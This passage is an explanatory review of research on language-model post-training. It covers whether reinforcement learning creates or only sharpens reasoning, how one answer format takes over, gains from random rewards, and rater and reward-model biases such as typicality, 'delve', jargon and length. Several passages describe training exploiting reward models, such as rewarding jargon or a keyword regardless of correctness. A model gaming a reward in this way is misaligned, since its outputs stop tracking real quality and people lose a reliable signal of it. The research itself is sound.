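This also suggests why penalties can help in on-policy training and do harm in offline training. A wrong answer the model has just sampled is usually a likely one, so making it less likely frees a lot of probability. A rejected answer from a fixed dataset may be one the model would almost never give.

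DPO may displace a rare preferred answer, but it is not certain to. The preferred answers in Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments were common before DPO started, so the experiments do not measure how often rare ones would be displaced. Training on the preferred answers with SFT, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they had no SFT model, at least raises the rare answer's probability directly before DPO begins.

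### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming only makes a model's existing solutions more reliable or also produces new ones, roughly the difference between elicitation and creation. All the studies below use verifiable rewards, not human preferences. They also use different criteria for calling a solution absent, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

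In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics they used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. They ran similar comparisons for code and for problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 steadily fell.

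Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts. If training raises one rate to 80% and lowers the other to 0.01%, average accuracy rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to about 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

A model given hundreds of attempts may also guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On the grade-school maths set GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

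The researchers counted a solution as absent if none of the k sampled answers was correct. They also found that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model and resembled the answers the base model gives most readily, though they tested this on only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model. Supplying solutions from outside gave a different result. A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k they tried.

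The main reply came from Liu and colleagues (2025), who argued that with enough training a model can solve problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. Their method for much longer reinforcement learning, ProRL, uses GRPO with a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, each replacement lets the reward multiply the probabilities again, so a rare answer can become more likely in stages.

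Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom also worked on ProRL, re-examined the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. They asked the second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and its starting model the same 3,404 questions. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task, and counted a question as within a model's reach if any of its attempts passed.

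| Who solved the question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some questions will change columns by chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand tries may not solve it in a given sample. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics.

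The details support each side on different tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training greatly improved something the model could already do. On three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead however many samples the researchers drew. On a leg-counting task, that earlier model scored 28% with one attempt against the starting model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. Longer training therefore enabled the model to solve some new problems, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

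Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same mathematics dataset with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. SFT kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. But the reinforcement learning model often did better with few attempts. On Minerva, for instance, it scored 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the SFT model, but with 256 attempts it scored 55%, compared with 67%.

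### Moves that were nearly absent

Researchers can look at the probabilities directly in chess, because a position has a limited number of legal moves and a chess program can identify the best one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on puzzles using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise. They estimated how likely each move was by averaging over 128 samples of the model's written analysis.

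On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already ranked among its top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and during reinforcement learning the right move became the most likely.

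To check whether training had merely sharpened the SFT model's preferences, they raised all its probabilities to some power and rescaled them. This makes the most likely moves even more likely but never changes how the moves rank. For the 50-million-parameter model they analysed, the best-fitting power explained only about 17% of the change after 750 steps.

On hard puzzles, training also increasingly strengthened the SFT model's wrong first choice, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Wrong moves could not have earned any reward on these puzzles, which were used only for testing, so their rise must have come from what the model learned on other positions. Shen and colleagues think this mixture of gains for right and wrong moves explains why pass@16 barely improved in their larger models.

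However, "nearly absent" overstates how rare these moves are. A move with a probability of just under 5% appears in about a third of groups of eight samples, so GRPO could find it easily. The study is good evidence that training can reorder a model's choices, but it provides much less evidence about answers that a training run might never sample.

The model also has to learn enough about the subject in pretraining to give the right answer some small probability. Among Shen and colleagues' models, those with a lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), researchers trained general-purpose Qwen and Llama models on chess puzzles. The models soon stopped improving, even when they had first imitated 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3. The researchers suspect that the models had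 not learned enough about chess in pretraining.

### Building a rare answer from common parts

The strongest evidence that training can produce something new comes from an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) created a set of rules for rewriting strings made from 20 symbols. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". They pretrained a small model on long chains of these single steps, both forwards and backwards. In post-training, the model had to reduce a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and it received a reward of 1 only if its output was in the right format and ended in the right symbol.

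Two in five of the training problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the limit, so the model needed shortcuts for them. For example, it can work out from the two rules above that "bae" reduces to "a" and write that as one step. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps.

The researchers tested the pretrained model on 16 problems at each of five levels of difficulty, with 1,024 attempts per problem. It solved 10 at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at all five levels within 16 attempts. The combined steps were absent from the pretraining data by design, and complete solutions to the hardest problems were also absent from a large sample of the pretrained model's answers.

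The model could learn the parts of those solutions one at a time, even though a complete solution was practically impossible to sample at the start. The training problems came only from the first three levels, and 60% came from the easiest. The model first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations, it began to use more valid shortcuts, and by about 12,500 it used them more often than single steps. It learned shortcuts on easier problems, where it succeeded often enough to be rewarded, and could then use them on harder ones.

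Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with a simpler method, which trains the model to imitate only successful answers. The simpler method improved faster at first and then levelled off. A successful answer sometimes includes an invalid step that did no harm, and the model learns to imitate that step too. GRPO also trains on failed answers, so it makes an invalid step less likely if the step is more common in a prompt's failed answers than in its successful ones.

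The result again depended on the pretraining text. The shortcuts themselves did not appear in that text, but useful ones never became established when it contained few runs of consecutive reductions. Adding more reductions did not help unless they were also consecutive.

A follow-up with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to tiny models. The researchers used SFT to teach the model to simplify logical circuits, written in an invented notation, one simplification at a time. On four levels of problems that were too long for this approach, the SFT model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at the respective levels with 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. It correctly applied one kind of shortcut in 7 of 9 circuits, although neither SFT nor the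 GRPO problems had required it.

These results conflict less with those of Yue and colleagues than the dispute suggests. Training on a standard set of mathematics problems mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones, while training on problems with a suitable range of difficulty can lead a model to solutions it practically never produced before. Neither result shows whether training can find an answer the model gives once in a million attempts. If 1,024 attempts produce no success, the true success rate could be as high as about one in 340, at 95% confidence. With 8,192 unsuccessful attempts, it could be as high as about one in 2,700.

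### From correct answers to styles and opinions

The arithmetic of sampling is the same for a sarcastic reply as for a proof, but other parts of this evidence apply less well to styles and opinions, which are usually rare for different reasons. A long proof is rare because every step has to be right. An unpopular opinion may take one sentence, which the model can write well but seldom does. A small change to the prompt can make such an opinion common, as the clause about wildlife did for the advice to keep the moss, so developers who know what they are looking for can often find it without millions of samples.

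A reward model also gives partial credit. It gives eight plain answers slightly different scores, whereas an automatic check fails every proof that contains a mistake, so a group of eight failures gives no training signal. Suppose that strong sarcasm appears once in a million answers, but a slightly wry tone appears once in a hundred. About 8% of groups of eight will then contain a wry answer. If the reward model scores that tone higher, training makes it more common, and stronger sarcasm may become easier to sample. The behaviour would then emerge in small stages, as in the rewriting experiment, though none of the studies above tested this with human preferences.

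Pass@k is less useful for opinions, because a contested question has no correct answer whose presence in a large sample would show that nothing was lost. A model that loses one of two correct proofs can still solve the problem, and most users will not mind, but no other answer can replace a lost position on a contested question. These studies also do not show whether rank bias affects rare opinions that a reward model scores highly. The evidence on likelihood displacement applies more directly to opinions, since Razin and colleagues used DPO and many of their prompts asked for agreement or disagreement.

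The accuracy of the reward matters most for the rarest answers. Lean can check a proof however unusual it is, but a reward model's score for an unfamiliar answer is only an estimate. A longer search gives training more chances to find an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

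## When the pretraining data are known, which style wins?

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained their own models from scratch on public text (*Echo Chamber*, 2025). They mixed in worked maths solutions in formats that a simple text search can recognise, and counted how often each format appeared as training went on.

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Most of them learned from two large collections of mathematical text and code, plus some combination of three sets of solutions:

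- TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each a short Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, with looser Python code between a pair of special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary prose.

Reinforcement learning started from the base model, with no SFT stage. The researchers trained on GSM8K questions with a verifiable reward, and when an answer contained code, they ran it and checked the result. The reward did not depend on the format, so a format could become more common only by producing more right answers or through some side effect of training.

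A 150-million-parameter model that had trained on all three sets at first answered in a mixture of formats. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), nearly all its answers were TinyGSM functions, and its accuracy rose fastest in the same period. The share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training.

### Frequency, accuracy or size

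A format could win because the model used it most before reinforcement learning, because the model was most often right when using it, or because it best suits a model of that size. Three of the runs help distinguish between these explanations.

| Model and solution sets | Winning format | Most used at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No (28% against 62%) | Yes |
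| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1B, all three sets | Prose | No (used least) | No |

In the first run, a format that made up 28% of answers displaced one that made up 62%, so a style can win without being the most common. Overall, starting accuracy was a better predictor than starting frequency. In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the format that was most accurate at the start took over, and for the small models that was TinyGSM.

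For the second run, the researchers doubled the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. This hardly changed how often the base model used each format, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant during fine-tuning. The model ended up less accurate than in the first run. The researchers call this a failure mode and do not explain it. Memorisation is one possible explanation, though they did not test it. They measured accuracy on GSM8K's test questions but gave rewards on its training questions, and OpenMathInstruct1 derives partly from those training questions. After eight passes, the model may have memorised enough solutions in this format to earn more reward in training than the format's test accuracy would suggest. TinyGSM also draws on the GSM8K training questions, but the model went through it only once.

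The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture as the small model that had switched to TinyGSM. At the start it used prose least, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate than its prose answers. Prose still became its main format, and it finished more accurate than the small model. The larger model also differed from the small one on the first run's mixture, where it settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to reach right answers in prose. If so, the winning format depends on how accurate each format can become during training, which starting accuracy predicts only roughly.

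A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning can be only a rough guide to its accuracy afterwards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, from different points in its training, that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correctness rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

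Frequency in the pretraining data still matters, but less directly. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained small models on one, two, four or eight passes over TinyGSM. The model trained on eight passes gained the most from reinforcement learning and ended up the most accurate. More text in a format can make a model better at that format, and the OpenMathInstruct1 runs suggest this can happen even if the base model doesn't use the format more often.

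### Why one format takes nearly everything

A model that solved the training objective exactly would not switch so completely to one format. With a penalty as small as the one in most of these runs (β = 0.001), it would drop wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. The actual starting shares were 28% for TinyGSM and 62% for OpenMathInstruct1. If 40% of the TinyGSM answers to some question were right and 20% of the OpenMathInstruct1 answers were, right answers in the two formats would make up 11.2% and 12.4% of all answers. The model would then use TinyGSM only about 47% of the time, even though TinyGSM is twice as accurate on that question.

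A real model takes time to learn which answers are right. It can learn which format to use much more quickly, because the first few tokens determine the format and the same choice is available on every question. As a simplification, suppose that each round of training multiplies a format's share by its average accuracy, and that the accuracies stay the same. TinyGSM's odds against OpenMathInstruct1 then double every round, and after five rounds it accounts for about 94% of answers in the two formats. A more accurate format can overcome a low starting share because its advantage compounds for as long as it lasts. If its odds also doubled every round, a format that started at one in a million would need about 20 rounds to reach one half, provided that training sampled it at all.

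When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01, PPO still made TinyGSM the main format, but some prose answers survived. Accuracy with one attempt was about the same, and the share of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave similar results to setting β to 0.001.

The effect is surprisingly large, given that the penalty is tiny even at β = 0.01. Moving entirely to a format that starts at 28% incurs a penalty of at least 0.013 points of reward, which a 1.3-percentage-point gain in accuracy would offset. The penalty may have slowed the shift to one format more than it changed the best outcome. With GRPO, the same increase in β did not preserve the other formats. The researchers think this is because their software subtracts the penalty from the reward in PPO but adds it to the loss in GRPO.

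Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the model answers each question 64 times and then trains on its correct answers. Over three rounds, this shifted the output formats only slightly towards TinyGSM. Each round restarted from the original base model, which they suspect kept the changes from building up.

Details that don't affect correctness can spread along with a winning format. One small model was trained only on TinyGSM before reinforcement learning, so it had learned only one format. During reinforcement learning, its outputs gradually converged on one kind of quotation mark for the description at the top of each function. Python accepts either kind, so the quotation mark itself could not have earned any reward.

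One style is less likely to take over when the questions call for different approaches. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that could reason forwards or backwards. They trained on a mixture of problems, some suited to forward reasoning and the rest to backward reasoning. When problems suited to forward reasoning made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the mixture, the models ended up using it in close to the same share of their answers. Reinforcement learning had taught them to match the method to the problem. GSM8K questions are much alike, so one format can be best for nearly all of them. People ask a chatbot for many different things, so different styles could win on different requests.

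### Habits of checking and revising

A format is easy to count but fairly superficial. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied habits of reasoning. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through the same PPO training, with their answers checked automatically, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

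The researchers looked for four behaviours in the answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. As Qwen's accuracy rose, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by first fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After this priming, reinforcement learning took Llama to Qwen's level or beyond. Priming with solutions that ended in the wrong answer worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Priming with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length as the real solutions, left Llama at about 30% to 35%.

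In models primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common, but setting intermediate goals and working backwards less common. When the researchers primed a model with only backtracking and one of the declining habits, the other habit persisted. A habit can therefore become rarer because the model has a more useful one available.

Counting how often a habit appears in the text can also mislead. Late in training, Qwen moved away from written checks, such as remarking that a product was too high, and tried one combination after another until it found a solution. A count of explicit checks would have fallen, although the model was still rejecting wrong combinations.

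Because the priming examples came from the same game as the later training, Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the pretraining text. They examined 200,000 documents from two public collections of mathematical text and found little checking or backtracking. They then selected documents that contained these habits, used another model to rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, but it improved little when the added text was the same length and showed few of these habits.

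Llama's original pretraining data presumably contained some examples of checking and backtracking, since ordinary mathematical writing does. But reinforcement learning did not bring out these habits until the researchers made them more common. This is some of the best evidence that a useful behaviour can be too rare for training to bring out, and that a fairly small amount of text can change that.

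### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pretraining exposure exactly. They generated arithmetic word problems in which the same calculation can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of them. One setting appeared in problems of every length, from 2 to 20 operations. Another appeared only in problems with 2 operations, and they varied its share of the pretraining data. They then trained each model with GRPO on 200,000 problems of all lengths, half in each setting.

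Each model got 128 attempts at a problem, and a solution counted only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning did not enable the model to apply its skills in the rarer setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1% it did, even on problems with 20 operations. The models had plenty of practice problems in the rarer setting during reinforcement learning, so they probably failed because they produced too few right answers to learn from.

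The minimum in this experiment is between 0.1% and 1%, but it will differ for other models. If the percentages refer to tokens, 0.1% is 10 million tokens, which was too little here, whereas 8.3 million were enough to change how Llama responded to training. Llama was about thirty times larger, had already trained on a vast amount of text, and received the new material all together at the end.

OLMo-2 also shows how much late training can matter. After its main pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, it goes through mid-training on selected high-quality and task-focused data. Mao and colleagues found that the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% of the text it had been trained on by then, raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 2.5% to 13.5%. A behaviour's share of the whole corpus can therefore be a poor guide to how well the model has learned it.

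Zhang and colleagues varied the setting of the problems, not the style of the answers. A model that has barely seen a setting may be unable to solve problems in it, but models can already produce most rare styles. Their threshold may therefore be too high for a style such as sarcasm. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning let models solve new problems when the training problems were slightly longer than those in pretraining. On problems of familiar length, it only made models more reliable, which fits the evidence from rewriting rules and logical circuits.

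### What random rewards strengthen

If reinforcement learning spreads a style because the style earns more reward, rewards that carry no information should have no consistent effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarding each answer by coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points, and even rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points.

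Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. Making code more common in this model's answers tends to raise its accuracy. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

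Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to GRPO's usual cap, which limits both increases and decreases in a token's probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 90% cannot become 20% more likely, so the cap never limits its increases, but it can limit its decreases. Random rewards push a token up as often as down, so likely tokens tend to drift upwards. When the researchers removed the cap, accuracy under random rewards rose or fell by chance from run to run.

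Random rewards thus reinforced a behaviour that was already present in most answers. Two other models in the same study wrote code even more often, but code made their answers worse.

| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change in code use when right answers earned the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Rose, then gradually fell |
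| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Fell |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Fell |

Rewarding right answers made code less common in both of these models, so plain-language reasoning spread from a starting share of about 8% in one and 2% in the other. Averaged over the rewards that changed Qwen2.5-7B's approach, questions on which it switched from code to plain language accounted for 94% of its gain in accuracy. (The 40% accuracy for OLMo without code rests on only about ten answers.)

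The OLMo base model never wrote code on these problems. As with the moss advice, SFT made a common behaviour rare. Here that behaviour was answering without code, and reinforcement learning brought some of it back.

The accuracy gains from random rewards may depend partly on the model having memorized the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. They conclude that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems and that random rewards help the model recall the answers. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones.

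This objection is mainly about accuracy and does not by itself explain why code became more common. But memory may also affect how often the model uses code. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model stopped using code when they retold familiar problems with a different story, and they suspect it had seen many similar code solutions in pretraining.

Contamination also cannot explain every gain. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, and random rewards still produced large improvements in some runs with OLMo-2 checkpoints from mid-training. They then trained two checkpoints, one from the end of the main pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Since the training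 signal was the same, the difference must come from the models.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports gains from spurious rewards on two kinds of task for a Llama model, even though that model almost never writes code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the competing explanations, including the possibility that stronger models are less vulnerable to bad rewards. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings for the cap.

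### How rare were these styles?

All of these experiments used verifiable rewards, or random or incorrect substitutes for them. The styles that spread were not very rare before training. TinyGSM started at 28% of answers in the run where it overtook a more common format, and plain language started at 2% in the OLMo SFT model. In groups of eight answers, a style with a 28% share appears at least once in 93% of groups, and one with a 2% share in 15%, so both appeared often enough for training to reinforce them.

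A style that occurs in one in a million answers would have had a 6% chance of appearing at least once among the roughly 60,000 answers in the first epoch of Zhao and colleagues' training, and a 45% chance over all ten epochs.

Correctness rewards also favour a style only through its effect on the answer. Raters see the style itself and can prefer it even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate. Shao and colleagues came closer to this when they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong. Within 20 training steps, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 99%. Rewarding a style directly can evidently increase its use very quickly, at least when the style is already common.

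No published study appears to have varied how common a style is in pretraining and then trained the models on human or simulated preferences. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closest, though it provides evidence about suppressing a style rather than amplifying one. It describes models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text and then treated with several methods for reducing toxicity. Models pretrained on more toxic text produced more of it at first but were easier to detoxify, although this advantage may shrink if the pretraining data contain too much.

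*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that use SFT to raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer before reinforcement learning, but these also rely on automatic checks. Experiments that plant opinions in pretraining text address a related question. Researchers could test styles directly by adapting Zhao and colleagues' method. They could vary one format's share of the worked solutions from 10% down to 0.001%, then train each resulting model on comparisons from simulated raters who prefer that format by a known margin.

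## What do raters and reward models favour?

Training makes an answer more common when its reward is high compared with those of the model's other answers. In preference fine-tuning, that reward depends largely on what raters like and on what the reward model learns from their choices. The studies below concern the preferences of humans, or of AI models that stand in for them, not verifiable rewards.

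### A preference for the familiar

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters share this tendency, which they call typicality bias, and that it helps to explain why chatbots repeat themselves. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

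plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so makes no difference. Here r_true is the answer's real quality. The logarithm measures how typical the answer is, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives conventional text a higher probability. A positive α means that raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, 6,874 in all, were compared to see how far the more probable answer also got the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model to measure typicality, and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's. Both estimates are far from zero, but they come from a correlation, and some of α may reflect quality. One of two equally correct answers can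 be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the training objective gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which widens the gap between common and rare answers. Suppose that when asked for a joke about coffee, a model tells one joke 10% of the time and an equally funny one 0.1% of the time. Without the bias, training would leave their ratio at 100 to 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the ratio becomes about 1,400 to 1. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the ratio is about 25 trillion to 1.

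The last figure is probably far too high. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, as is usual, α must be divided by the answer's length before it goes into the formula. For two 20-token jokes at β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.29 and the ratio about 370 to 1, so the rare joke becomes less likely relative to the common one but can still appear.

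The formula also uses the same model to measure typicality and as the reference model. In the standard recipe, the reference model is the SFT model, but the base model is the better guide to what people find familiar. Typicality bias would therefore pull answers back towards what was common in the pretraining text, even where SFT had made something else normal.

### The case of "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The 21 words were far rarer in collections of news, Wikipedia text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. This suggests that they were also uncommon in ChatGPT's pretraining data, which OpenAI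 has not published.

Juzek and Ward tested whether raters were responsible by asking 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the version without the listed words about 58% of the time. They may already have associated "delve" with AI. The abstracts containing the words may also have been worse, because the researchers had made ChatGPT work several into each one.

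Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), used a better design. They first had the base and finished versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the finished model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. The finished model had also gone through SFT and safety training, not just DPO, so this comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

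For the rating experiment, the finished model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward chose 30 abstracts and, for each, paired a version containing many of the favoured words with one of similar length containing few. They recruited most participants in Africa and the rest in Asia, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

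The paper reports this as a significant preference, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The main test treats every rating as independent, although there were only 30 pairs and each person rated up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for this but tests the estimate against 0% instead of 50%. The same figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes an even split.

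If the preference is real, it could account for the 29-fold rise in "underscore", even if it is too slight for any rater to notice. This would require a small enough penalty. In the exact solution, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the word-rich version over the other by only 2.6 at β = 0.1, but by about 15,000 at β = 0.01.

Rater preference would not explain the rise of "nuanced", the word that rose most. Participants chose the word-rich version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs, though the researchers noticed this difference only afterwards. The study also does not show that raters like "delve", because it excluded texts with the best-known AI words. Raters may have liked "delve" before it became notorious, but neither experiment could test that.

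### Lists, jargon and length

The evidence is clearer for features that readers notice more easily. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much. But the reward models favoured jargon and vagueness far more than people did, so they disagreed with the majority of raters in more than half of the pairs for each feature.

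All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of these, raters chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair used them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. The raters' preference for jargon was slight, but the reward models seem to have learned a strong one. Raters may have chosen answers with jargon because knowledgeable answers often contain it, and a reward model that can't judge the knowledge may reward the jargon instead.

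The rewritten pairs show that adding jargon raises the score, but not why. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. Preference data can reduce the bias, though this doesn't prove that preference data caused it.

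Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which preference training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data. It also cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

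### Different raters, different tastes

Preferences also vary with who is rating and in what setting. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal. The table gives some of their results. LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots. For PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers asked people to discuss topics related to their values.

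| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
| Refusal of the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Slang or informal language | Reddit | +7 |
| A definite opinion instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
| No personal opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM | −14 |
| Off-the-beaten-path recommendations | Community Alignment | −7 |

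Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Preference training could therefore amplify or suppress the same uncommon humour, depending on which comparisons developers use. Many developers mix datasets, so some opposing preferences could cancel out, while others could be determined by the dataset with the most comparisons.

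The penalty for off-the-beaten-path recommendations fits typicality bias, though this is one result from one dataset. The PRISM results are more relevant to opinions. Raters disliked one-sided answers and answers that avoided taking a position, and preferred answers that discussed several viewpoints.

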